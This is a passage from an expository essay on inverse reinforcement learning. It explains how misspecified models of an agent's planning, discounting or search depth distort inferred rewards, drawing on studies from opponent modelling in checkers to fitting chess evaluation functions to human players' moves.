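| One inferred reward function, discount 0.89 | 0.89 × 5.01 = 4.46 | 3.56 |

The agent picks $x$ about 71% of the time. The observer can explain this with a reward of 5.01 for leaving $x$, which makes $x$ the better choice. But under the observer's discount, the agent's actual rewards make $y$ better by about 9 points. Comparing the rewards under the agent's discount of 0.9 does not restore the guarantee, because the observer could equally well have inferred a reward function that also has large cancelling amounts and favours $y$ under that discount.

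Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of wrong transition probabilities with a grid where the agent's reward depends on the direction it moves. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same under either on the slippery grid. An observer who wrongly believes that every move goes where the agent intends can therefore infer a reward for moving right when the true reward function penalises it.

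These examples are correct, but they need unusual agents. Few real agents would accept a penalty of 900 for entering a state to get a reward of 1,005 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided the observer is sure that this doesn't rule out the true one. In the extreme case where only one transition has any reward, a wrong discount does no harm, because the discount doesn't affect which policies are best.

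Skalse and Abate's other main result concerns small errors in the observed policy. An agent that slightly prefers $x$ might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one that slightly prefers $y$ might choose $x$ 49.9% of the time. Their policies are almost identical, but their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their reward functions is 1. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly wrong.

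Requiring rewards to be large does not help, because most of a large reward function can consist of amounts that cancel out. But an observer who mistakes a slight preference in one direction for a slight preference in the other has made only a small mistake in ordinary terms. The distance between the two reward functions is still the largest possible, because it is computed after rescaling every reward function to the same length, regardless of how strongly the agent cares.

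### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong and colleagues measure errors differently. They describe the reward function by a few parameters $\theta$ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They use the KL divergence for the model error. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same.

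They first give another negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and for every reward function. The data consist of the demonstrator's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

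In their illustration, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give the most reward when $\theta$ is near 1, and low numbers when it is near 0. Here $\theta$ is near 0, but the demonstrator has a quirk that multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the policy as a whole. But an observer who sees a single choice, the number 1, wrongly infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

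Hong and colleagues point out that this case is contrived. It requires a bias at exactly the actions that appear in the data. The demonstrator would also rarely choose a number in such a narrow interval, so the data do not represent its usual behaviour.

Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single setting of the parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some $c>0$. Then

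$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, $\pi^*$ is the agent's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the observer's model of it.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives this bound:

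1. Score each setting of the parameters by how badly the observer's model predicts the agent's actions on average, using the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them.
2. The agent's own randomness sets a floor that no parameters can beat. At the true parameters $\theta^*$, the score is above this floor by exactly the KL divergence on the right of the formula.
3. The fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$ have the lowest score, so they can be better than $\theta^*$ by at most that divergence.
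4. If the score curves upwards at a rate of at least $c$, then moving a distance $e$ away from its lowest point raises it by at least $ce^2/2$. So $ce^2/2$ is at most the divergence, which is the bound.

This argument needs the curvature only in the observer's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the agent's real policy as well.

### A good fit is not a small model error

The model error in this theorem is easy to confuse with the quality of the fit. The model error is the difference between the agent's real behaviour and what the assumed planner would do if it had the agent's true objective. The quality of the fit is how closely the assumed planner reproduces that behaviour when given the objective the observer fitted to it.

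In the L and R example the fit is perfect, but the model error is large. With the agent's own scores of 2 and 5, a one-step planner would pick L about 5% of the time, while the agent picks it 88% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 2.3. If the observer limits the difference between the two scores to the range −3 to 3, then $c$ is about 0.045 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 103. The actual squared error is 25, since the observer infers a difference of +2 and the true difference is −3.

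An observer can't calculate the model error from the agent's actions, because the calculation requires knowing the agent's true objective. The theorem is therefore useful to someone who has independent reasons to trust the assumed planner, but it can't be used to check that planner by how well it fits the actions.

Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for particular biases. If the agent discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

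$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. Since even the badly wrong model in the L and R example has a divergence of only 2.3, the formula guarantees very little for patient agents. The case for optimism rests more on the experiments.

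### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

The simplest experiments by Hong and colleagues used three 8-by-4 grids. The simulated agent had to avoid lava, and could either head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, and considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

The researchers then gave the agent one of two biases while the observer still assumed it had none. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. Both the model error and the reward error grew with the bias. The reward error grew less than proportionally to the model error, and no small model error produced a large reward error.

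The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 actions, and the researchers repeated this with ten separate samples. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how much a unit of power would accelerate the craft. Another group was still learning because the researchers had stopped their training early.

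For human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model of the pilot was near-optimal at first, and the observer located the pad more accurately as the researchers mixed in more of the imitation policy.

These experiments are good evidence that disastrous inferences are not the norm, but the tests were fairly easy. The observer already knew what kind of thing the agent wanted and had to infer only one number in each task. In the human experiment, the model improved by moving closer to the correct model. Someone building a theory of human piloting would not have the correct model as a guide, and might improve the predictions while getting the reason for the crashes wrong. None of the simulated agents searched to a fixed depth,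 although heavy discounting has some of the same effects.

### The assumption that decides between them

The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are compatible. The counterexamples about discounts and transition probabilities rely on changes to the reward function that leave the observer's predictions unchanged. The likelihood is constant along such a change, so $c$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that one reward function fits best, and treat the lack of a unique answer as a separate problem.

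Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. Reward functions with nearly identical parameters can rank the options in opposite orders, as with the agents that choose $x$ 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. Multiplying every reward by a thousand also changes the parameters greatly without changing the ranking.

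Which results apply therefore depends largely on how freely the observer lets the reward function vary. The pessimistic results apply if the observer can assign any reward to any step. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the optimistic results are a better guide, because every change in the inferred position changes the predicted behaviour.

For a one-step Boltzmann-rational planner whose evaluation function is a weighted sum of features, the log-probability of every action is a concave function of the weights. It is strictly concave as long as the choices in the data vary enough to distinguish the weights. A deeper search can make the function non-concave, because it takes the best of several continuations and which one is best can change with the weights.

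Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid, where the value of going up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is optimal when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees the agent go up, values of $\theta$ in either range explain the move well, and values between them explain it poorly.

If an observer suspects that the agent searches deeply, assuming a one-step planner gives the well-behaved likelihood the theorem requires but may introduce a large model error. Assuming a deeper planner may reduce that error, but the theorem may then no longer apply.

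### What more data can and cannot fix

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for a method that first estimates the agent's policy and then calculates a reward function from it. The bounds assume that the agent follows the maximum-entropy model, and they cover errors in estimating the policy and the long-run values. But that model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so the method also returns a reward function for agents that choose in some other way. More data would bring the estimate closer to this function, which the paper describes as well defined but not necessarily the agent's own.

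How much an observer can learn also depends on how informative the agent's mistakes are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers agents that are still finding out what they like. One kind of learner satisfies only a "no-regret" condition, meaning its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that its latest action is the best one. But for every method of inferring the full reward function, there is some no-regret learner for which the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. For example, a learner that settles on soup might value pasta at 9 or at 0, and an observer may not be able to tell which from its choices.

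A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more about its rewards, because it keeps choosing the other options at rates that depend on how good they are. If its estimates converge on the truth, an observer who knows $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards can recover each reward by counting how often the learner takes each action. The extra information this gives the observer depends entirely on the assumption about where the learner's mistakes come from.

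Watching the agent under several sets of rules can remove much of the ambiguity that the pessimistic theorems depend on. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing those rules and analyzes the case where the agent does not quite fit the assumed maximum-entropy model. Once there is enough data, the loss from using the inferred reward function is at most a constant times the sum of a sampling error and the agent's shortfall, which is how much worse the agent does by its true reward function than an ideal maximum-entropy agent would. More demonstrations shrink the sampling error but do not remove the shortfall. If the only mistake is about how random the agent is, the upper bound on the shortfall grows with the square of that mistake, so halving the mistake cuts the bound to a quarter.

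This bound assumes that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the agent's behaviour under every set of rules. An agent that is slightly confused about its goal satisfies this assumption, but one with limited search depth may not. The agent that took 1 coin rather than walk to a prize of 3 behaved as if the prize were worth nothing. If a change in the rules put the prize one step away, the same agent would compare 1 with 3 and take the prize 88% of the time, as if it were worth 3. No single value for the prize explains both choices, so the bound does not cover this agent. An observer who watched it under both sets of rules could at least tell that the assumed planner was wrong.

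## Simulated agents whose true evaluation is known

The example of the agent that took 1 coin rather than walk to a prize of 3 specified the agent's planner and rewards, so readers could see what the observer got wrong. Researchers run the same kind of check by programming an agent with a known planner and evaluation or reward function. They record the agent's actions and give only that record to a second program, which fits a function to it. They then compare the fitted function with the one they wrote.

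Researchers can test whether the fitted model reproduces the agent's moves, or whether the fitted evaluation function matches the agent's own. They can run the first test on any agent, including a person. The second requires an agent whose evaluation function they already know, which is the main reason to use simulations.

### An opponent as a search depth and an evaluation function

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch wanted game programs to play differently against a novice than against an expert, as people do. In *The M\* Algorithm* (1994), they define a player as a strategy plus a model of the opponent. That model is itself a player, so it can contain a further model. A search depth and an evaluation function together determine a strategy.

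They first describe an algorithm that learns the opponent's search depth from its past moves, then one that learns both the depth and the evaluation function. If the learner already knows the function, it can find the depth by trial:

1. Take a recorded position and search it to depth 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Note which depths choose the move the opponent made.
3. Do this for every recorded position and keep the depth that agrees most often.

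In the L and R game, a one-step search using the agent's own scores picks R, while a two-step search picks L. An observer who knew those scores could therefore rule out depth 1 after seeing a noise-free agent pick L once.

When the function is unknown too, the learner can fit one for each candidate depth and keep the depth and function that best match the agent's moves. Suppose the evaluation function is a weighted sum of features. The position where the search ends after the chosen move must then score at least as high as the position where it ends after any other move. These conditions are linear in the weights, so standard methods can solve them quickly. But the weights also affect where the search ends, so the learner can guess some weights, search, solve for new weights, and repeat until they stop changing.

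Carmel and Markovitch's learner reached almost perfect agreement with a fixed opponent from few examples, provided the learner's features included all of the opponent's. The opponent also fit the learner's model of it, a program with a search depth and an evaluation function.

Having all the opponent's features makes a good fit possible, but extra features can make the search depth harder to identify. A learner whose only feature is coins would correctly infer the earlier coin-collecting agent's depth and evaluation function, because depth 2 fits perfectly and depth 1 does not. If the learner also has the pile feature, depth 1 fits just as well. Preferring the fit with fewer features would give the right answer here, but choosing by agreement with the agent's moves would not. In a game like checkers, a handful of features is unlikely to imitate a deep search exactly, so the danger there is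 probably an approximate match.

### What a wrong model of the opponent costs

Carmel and Markovitch wanted a model of the opponent in order to win games. Ordinary minimax assumes that the opponent uses the player's evaluation function with the sign reversed. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) presents an alternative as a generalisation of minimax. The method runs the opponent's search with the modelled function to predict its reply, then scores the resulting position with the player's own function.

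Donkers (2003) gives a small example in *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on this kind of search. The player can make a safe move worth 7 or a speculative move that allows two replies. The opponent wants the score to be low.

| Reply to the speculative move | Player's score | Score the player thinks the opponent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |

A player using minimax expects the second reply and makes the safe move, while a player who trusts the opponent model expects the first reply and makes the risky move. Trusting the model gets the player 8 instead of 7 if the model is right. If the opponent actually scores positions the same way the player does, it gets the player 6, which is worse than having no model.

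Carmel and Markovitch found the same pattern in checkers. According to Donkers, they varied the gaps between the two players' search depths and between the quality of their evaluation functions, then introduced errors into the modelled depth and function. With a correct model, their search beat minimax, and its advantage grew as the gaps widened. Wrong models could hurt performance. According to *online papers*, an annotated list of research on game-playing programs, overestimating the opponent's strength did so in their 1993 experiments.

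The evaluation function in the checkers tests was the player's material advantage minus 0.004 times the number of pieces on the board, so both players slightly preferred a board with fewer pieces. Minimax reverses the sign of the whole formula and therefore assumes that the opponent wants pieces to stay on. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the standard algorithm. A player with the correct model of its opponent avoids the mistake, even against an identical opponent. Donkers objects to this setup and argues that it would be more realistic to let both players know each other's preferences.

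Carmel and Markovitch also designed a version that allows each modelled score to be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. In Donkers's example, the ranges around 6 and 7 meet once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, and the player can no longer rule out the second reply. A cautious player then makes the safe move. With a very large $\varepsilon$, the method plays like minimax. The method needs a bound on the model's error, which agreement with past moves does not provide.

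### Agents with false beliefs or changing preferences

Carmel and Markovitch's learner assumed the right kind of opponent, but other researchers have deliberately simulated agents that don't fit the usual assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists methods for agents with particular flaws, including short-sightedness, mistaken beliefs about how the world works, and random errors that persist from one action to the next.

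In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) considered agents who choose where to eat, some of whom have false beliefs. Suppose a walker values noodles at 8 and a café meal at 5, but wrongly believes the noodle shop is closed, so goes to the café. An observer who assumes the walker knows the opening hours concludes that the walker values the café meal at least as much as the noodles.

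Evans and colleagues instead treat the agent's beliefs as unknown and use Bayes' rule to infer them together with the preferences. If the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely and sees a 20% chance that the walker believes the shop is closed, the probability that the walker prefers noodles falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The observer still favors the wrong preference, but a later visit to the noodle shop could correct the mistake.

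Other agents discount hyperbolically. A reward $d$ steps away might be worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value, so its value rises steeply just before the agent reaches the reward. Suppose a café meal is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 4. The café is 6 steps away, with a doughnut shop halfway there. Another shop in the same doughnut chain is 2 steps away in the opposite direction.

| Where the walker is | Café | Doughnut on the way | Doughnut in the other direction |
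|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 10/7 = 1.43 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| At the doughnut shop on the way | 10/4 = 2.5 | 4/1 = 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

A simulated walker sets out for a café but buys a doughnut on the way. Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive because it fails to foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent would foresee it and might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

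An observer who assumes consistent preferences and accurate foresight can't explain both choices. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. The observer has to dismiss one of the choices as a mistake. An observer who dismisses the first will conclude that the walker likes doughnuts better, when the meal is worth two and a half times as much. If the walker does the same thing every day, neither choice looks like a mistake, and the observer has good reason to try a model with hyperbolic discounting, which explains both.

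We know what the simulated agent wants because the programmer specified the values 10 and 4. With a human walker, calling the doughnut a lapse would mean judging which of two conflicting choices expresses the person's preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong would count that judgement as a normative assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues note that research of this kind has found people have little trouble allowing for each other's errors.

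### Why a known flaw can help the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built biased agents by changing parts of the backup rule, for instance to make the agent discount future rewards too heavily. They found that an observer who knows the bias can learn more about the rewards of a biased agent than about those of a perfectly rational one, but that an observer who mistakes the bias for random noise can do worse than someone who ignores the behaviour.

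A variant of the coin example illustrates both results. The agent can take 1 coin now or walk to a prize worth 6. The agent halves the value it places on the prize for each step of the walk.

| Steps to the prize | Prize as the agent sees it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Walks |
| 2 | 1.5 | Walks |
| 3 | 0.75 | Takes the coin |
| 4 | 0.375 | Takes the coin |

An observer who knows about the halving can tell from the second row that the prize is worth more than 4 and from the third that it is worth less than 8. A perfectly patient agent would walk all four times, revealing only that the prize is worth more than 1.

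Now suppose the observer assumes a patient agent that makes random errors. All four choices then look like the same choice between a coin and a prize, and the agent chooses the prize half the time. The best fit values the two equally, so the observer infers that the prize is worth 1 instead of 6. An observer who knew only that the prize was worth between 0 and 10 and guessed 5 would have been much closer.

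The observer can detect the mistake in the data, because the agent's choices change with distance and under the observer's model they would not. But the observer has to look for that pattern, which does not show in the overall error rate.

### Inferring how far the agent searches

If the observer is unsure of the planner, one remedy is to infer it along with the reward. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas do this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, where the unknown part of the planner is how long it runs. They assume a search procedure that gives a usable answer whenever it stops, such as a search that goes one level deeper each round. The number of rounds is the budget. In the simplest case, where an agent keeps the same budget throughout, the probability of its actions is

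$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{b}p(b)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t;R)$$

where $p(b)$ is the probability of budget $b$ and $\pi_b$ is the policy that the search produces with that budget and reward function $R$. Fitting adjusts the rewards and the budget probabilities together.

This can resolve the case that ended the previous section. There, an agent that sees one step ahead walked towards a prize of 3 only 27% of the time from two steps away, but 88% of the time from one step away. If the observer assumes a two-step planner, the best fit has the prize worth about 1.3 and predicts 57% at both distances. A one-step planner with the prize at 3 fits both percentages exactly. After ten choices at each distance, the record is typically about 60 times as probable under the one-step planner, so the observer learns both the right planning depth and the right reward.

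The inference works because the prize must have the same value at both distances. If the observer could score every state separately, the inferred budget would mean little. The observer also has to choose which search procedure's running time to infer, and would still infer a budget, probably a small one, for an agent that follows a habit.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundersen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to assume much less. In one of their methods, the observer first sees an agent's policies on many small grids, together with the true rewards. It uses these to train a neural network to predict the agent's policy from a reward function. The network is a value iteration network, which is built to imitate repeated backup. Given a new policy whose reward function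 is unknown, the observer keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the network's output matches the policy.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could yield better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong one. But replacing an exact planner with a trainable network reduced accuracy by much more than learning the bias increased it. They concluded that observers would need to make some assumptions about human biases for the foreseeable future.

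Schwarzer and colleagues remove the planner. They train a network, again on tasks with known rewards, to predict the reward of a state from the state and the agent's behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, with 5,000 pairs of policies and reward functions, their network did at least as well as the value iteration network for all six kinds of agent, with and without random errors, and came close to the maximum score. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the earlier method lost accuracy by learning a planner and then working backwards through it. The method was therefore at least partly responsible for the 2019 pessimism about learned biases.

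They also simulated a robot arm, with some very bad demonstrations. In one set the arm moved to a mirror image of the goal, in another it circled a wrong position, and in a third it only gestured towards the goal of a task that required picking up an object and placing it there. A new robot trained on the rewards the network inferred from the gestures scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

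Systematic errors did less damage than noise. A mirrored demonstration contains as much information about the goal as a direct one, as long as the observer has learned to reverse it. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish Mindermann and Armstrong's anti-rational agent from a rational one with opposite aims, but an observer who has seen the agent act on known rewards can easily identify it.

The method needs many training tasks and labelled states. With the circling demonstrations, 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task gave a score of 0.93 for reaching and 0.78 for picking and placing. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. When the labelled states missed regions that the new robot could explore, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks there, which the robot could exploit.

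The method also requires new agents to behave like those in the training data. An observer trained on mirrored demonstrations would place the goal on the wrong side if a new agent moved straight to it.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with unlimited data, the network's output converges to the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. This average is the right one to use when acting on the agent's behalf, but it may not be a reward function the agent could have. If the behaviour leaves it equally likely that the agent gets 10 only for a red door or 10 only for a blue one, the average is 5 for each. The experiments also can't distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same policy, because they score an inferred function by how well a new policy trained on it performs.

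### Recovering a learner's own estimates

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, come closer to asking whether a fitted evaluation is the agent's own. Their agent plays slot machines and gradually learns which one pays best. They try to recover the agent's current estimates of the payouts, even if those estimates are wrong. Most earlier work on this problem tried to infer the machines' true payouts, which is difficult because a good learner soon stops playing the bad machines.

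Their reference agent keeps an estimate $\mu_a$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ for each machine $a$, and plays it with probability

$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is a fixed increasing function and $\kappa$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer knows $v$, the agent's initial uncertainty and how noisy the payouts are. The uncertainties then depend only on how often the agent has played each machine, so the observer can calculate them. Applying the inverse of $v$ to each probability gives $z_a=v^{-1}(q_a)$, and the difference between the estimates for machines $a$ and $b$ is

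$$\mu_a-\mu_b=z_a\sigma_a-z_b\sigma_b$$

With the exact probabilities, the observer recovers the agent's own differences exactly.

Suppose two machines both have uncertainty 0.5, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agent plays the first machine 70% of the time, it must estimate that machine's payout to be 0.52 higher. An observer who measures 70.9% instead infers a difference of 0.55. But if the true figure is 99% and the observer measures 99.9%, the inferred difference rises from 2.33 to 3.09. The same error of 0.9 percentage points changes the result about thirty times as much, because an agent that almost always plays one machine behaves almost the same whether the difference in estimated payout is large or very large.

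The observer also needs more than one action to estimate a probability. In one set of simulations, the agent kept its probabilities fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 plays. With four machines and 20,000 plays in total, the paper's formula gives 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true value for batches of 500, and within about 4 for batches of 2,000. Larger batches also slow the agent's learning.

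Petriconi and colleagues then consider agents that differ from the reference agent, and measure the difference in two ways. Policy mismatch is the largest difference between the two agents' choice probabilities when both have seen the same history. Gap mismatch is the largest difference between their internal estimates of how much worse one machine is than another, again with the same history. The average error in the recovered estimates is at most

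$$c\,\varepsilon_{\text{policy}}\,B_T+\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

where $c$ grows as the agent's choices become more one-sided, and $B_T$ shrinks towards zero over time if the agent learns well. More data do not reduce the second term. If the agent forms its estimates in a different way from the reference agent, the bound allows that difference to pass straight into the observer's answer.

Thompson sampling is a popular method in which the agent draws a random guess for each machine from its beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess. It has no gap mismatch because it can update its beliefs just as the reference agent does, and its choice probabilities were also fairly close to the reference agent's. Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration form their estimates differently from the reference agent. Their gap mismatch was largest at the start and declined as they gathered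 data, but their choices differed more from the reference agent's than Thompson sampling's did, especially with many machines. Using the wrong function for $v$ caused an error that stayed bounded in the simulations.

These results are encouraging for observers whose model is nearly right, but the tests covered favourable cases. In the comparison of different learners, the observer used exact choice probabilities. Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which the policy mismatch stayed below 0.2. They counted errors only when the agent played a machine other than its overall favourite and was almost evenly divided between the two, giving each a probability of at least 0.4. All other rounds counted as zero error in the average, so the average falls as the agent settles on one machine, even if the observer's estimates in the counted rounds get no better.

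### Agents whose planner nobody wrote

Petriconi and colleagues could calculate the gap mismatch because they knew the learners' internal estimates and could run the reference agent on the same history. Nobody can calculate it for a person whose estimates are unknown. A small mismatch in simulation is evidence about people only to the extent that people form estimates as the simulated learners do.

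All the simulated agents had a reward or evaluation function, because testing a method requires a known function to compare its result with. These experiments can therefore show how often a method finds the wrong function, but not how often it assigns a function to an agent that has none, such as Shannon's dictionary machine.

Tasks with known rewards are a partial substitute for a known planner, and researchers already use them with people. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work that uses the fact that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate a driver's skill, and other work that infers what people believe about how a system responds to their controls. To apply the result to a task whose goal is unknown, the observer has to assume that people plan the same way there, but someone who thinks carefully in a paid experiment may act out of habit at home.

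Knowing an agent's reward doesn't reveal its evaluation function. A chess player wants to win, for example, but that doesn't tell us how the player scores a position in the middle of the game. To train a network like Schwarzer and colleagues' to infer evaluation functions, researchers would need many players whose evaluations they already knew. They could use chess programs, but applying the network to people would mean assuming that a person's moves depend on the person's evaluations in the same way as a program's do.

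## Human players: functions fitted to moves and checked against other data

Chess players of every strength want to win, so when a beginner and a club player choose different moves in the same position, the reason probably lies in how they evaluate positions or how they search. Programmers usually weaken a chess program by cutting its search short or adding random blunders. In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) instead fitted the program's evaluation function to the games of weak players, because they wanted it to play at the level of a chosen group of people.

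### Four chess functions fitted to moves alone

The games came from players with Elo ratings of about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600. A 1000 player is roughly a beginner and a 1600 player an average club player, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time. The program scored a position by adding up 332 weighted features, such as the value of each type of piece, the squares the pieces stood on, and a few facts about pawns and rooks. Paulsen and Fürnkranz took one position from every five moves of each game and assumed that the player preferred the chosen move to each of the alternatives, which averaged about 29 per position. This gave them between 600,000 and 2.4 million comparisons per rating group.

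They could not simply compare the positions straight after each move. If White's queen takes a defended pawn, White is a pawn ahead for a moment and then loses the queen. The program therefore searched onwards from each candidate move, assuming the best play for both sides, and Paulsen and Fürnkranz used the position where that line ended. For each comparison they looked for weights that satisfied

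$$h(d(P_i))>h(d(P_j))$$

where $P_i$ is the position after the move played, $P_j$ the position after an alternative, $d(P)$ the end of the program's best line from $P$, and $h$ the weighted sum of features. These are the same kind of linear conditions that Carmel and Markovitch's checkers learner used. That learner also estimated how deeply its opponent searched, which Paulsen and Fürnkranz left for future work. They used the program's own search for all four groups, so the fit treats a beginner who fails to see the recapture as someone who willingly swapped a queen for a pawn.

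The fitted functions correctly labelled an estimated 67% of the moves played as preferred, and an estimated 73% of the moves they labelled as preferred were the ones played. The figures were almost the same for all four groups. Because the functions learned from pairs of moves, a function can rank the move played above most of its 29 alternatives and still put another one first. The figures therefore don't mean that the program would find a player's move two times in three.

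Most of the weights made sense. The functions penalised doubled, isolated and backward pawns, and valued knights more highly away from the edge of the board. But the queen was worth only slightly more than five pawns, while chess players usually count it as nine. A rook was worth about 3.3 pawns instead of 5, and a bishop about 2.5 instead of 3. With these weights, a player should be willing to give up a queen for a rook and a bishop.

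### What a cheap queen could mean

Weak players may really undervalue the queen. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guessed instead that weak players blunder so often that even winning a queen doesn't secure the game. The queen's value rose slightly between the 1400 and 1600 groups, which fits this guess, though they said it needed more evidence. For the guess to explain the fitted value, players would also have to sense that an extra queen helps them less than it should and choose their moves accordingly, because the fit used only moves and not the results of games.

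Players may also value the queen at nine pawns but sometimes fail to notice that it is in danger. Even rare oversights can lower the fitted value substantially. Suppose a player is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, scores a pawn at 1 and a queen at 9, and can either make a safe move or take a pawn and lose the queen. When the player sees the threat, the choice is between 0 and −8, and the player almost always makes the safe move. One time in fifty, the player overlooks the threat, compares 0 with 1, and takes the pawn 73% of the time. Overall, the player makes the safe move 98.5% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ and no oversights can match that figure only with a gap of 4.2 between the two moves, which makes the queen worth 5.2 pawns.

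The fitting method could also have lowered the queen's fitted value. In most positions a player has no reason to give up the queen, and any value high enough to rule out giving it away fits the moves equally well. Paulsen and Fürnkranz used a ranking support vector machine, which keeps weights small unless larger ones improve the fit.

A record of moves can separate these explanations only if the observer knows in which positions the player sees the captures. In those positions, a player who undervalues the queen would still accept a rook and a bishop for it, while a player who only overlooks threats would refuse. But identifying those positions requires knowing how the player searches, which is in doubt.

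Paulsen and Fürnkranz were reassured by the similarity of the four functions, because independent fits were unlikely to agree by chance. They were right that sampling error did not cause the queen's low value. But all four fits assumed the same search, and if that search was wrong for all four groups, it could have distorted all four functions in the same way.

Even the right search would leave some of the weights ambiguous. The fitted knight was worth about a tenth of a pawn more than the bishop, and Paulsen and Fürnkranz suggested that weaker players may prefer knights. But the function also scores each square a knight can stand on. Adding a tenth of a pawn to all of those squares and subtracting a tenth from the knight's base value would not change the score of any position.

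### Evaluation functions that played almost equally well

When the four functions played one another, they differed much less in strength than the players they were fitted to. A 1600 player should score about 97% against a 1000 player. The function fitted to 1600 players scored 63.5% against the one fitted to 1000 players with a search two moves deep, counting each side's move separately, and 53% with a search four moves deep.

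Paulsen and Fürnkranz also entered the programs on an internet chess server, where they played mostly against people. These are their ratings in fast games:

| Players the function was fitted to | Rating with a one-move search | Rating with as deep a search as time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1088 | 1839 |
| 1200 | 1143 | 1874 |
| 1400 | 1122 | 1891 |
| 1600 | 1105 | 1898 |

A deeper search added more than 700 points to every program, while changing the evaluation function made a difference of less than 60. The fitted weights captured very little of what made the 1600 players better than the 1000 players.

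This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the players differed mainly in their search or in how often they overlooked things. A program that uses these weights never misses anything within its search, so it wouldn't reproduce any weakness that came from oversights. The players may also have differed in knowledge that none of the 332 features could express.

### A model of people playing four-in-a-row

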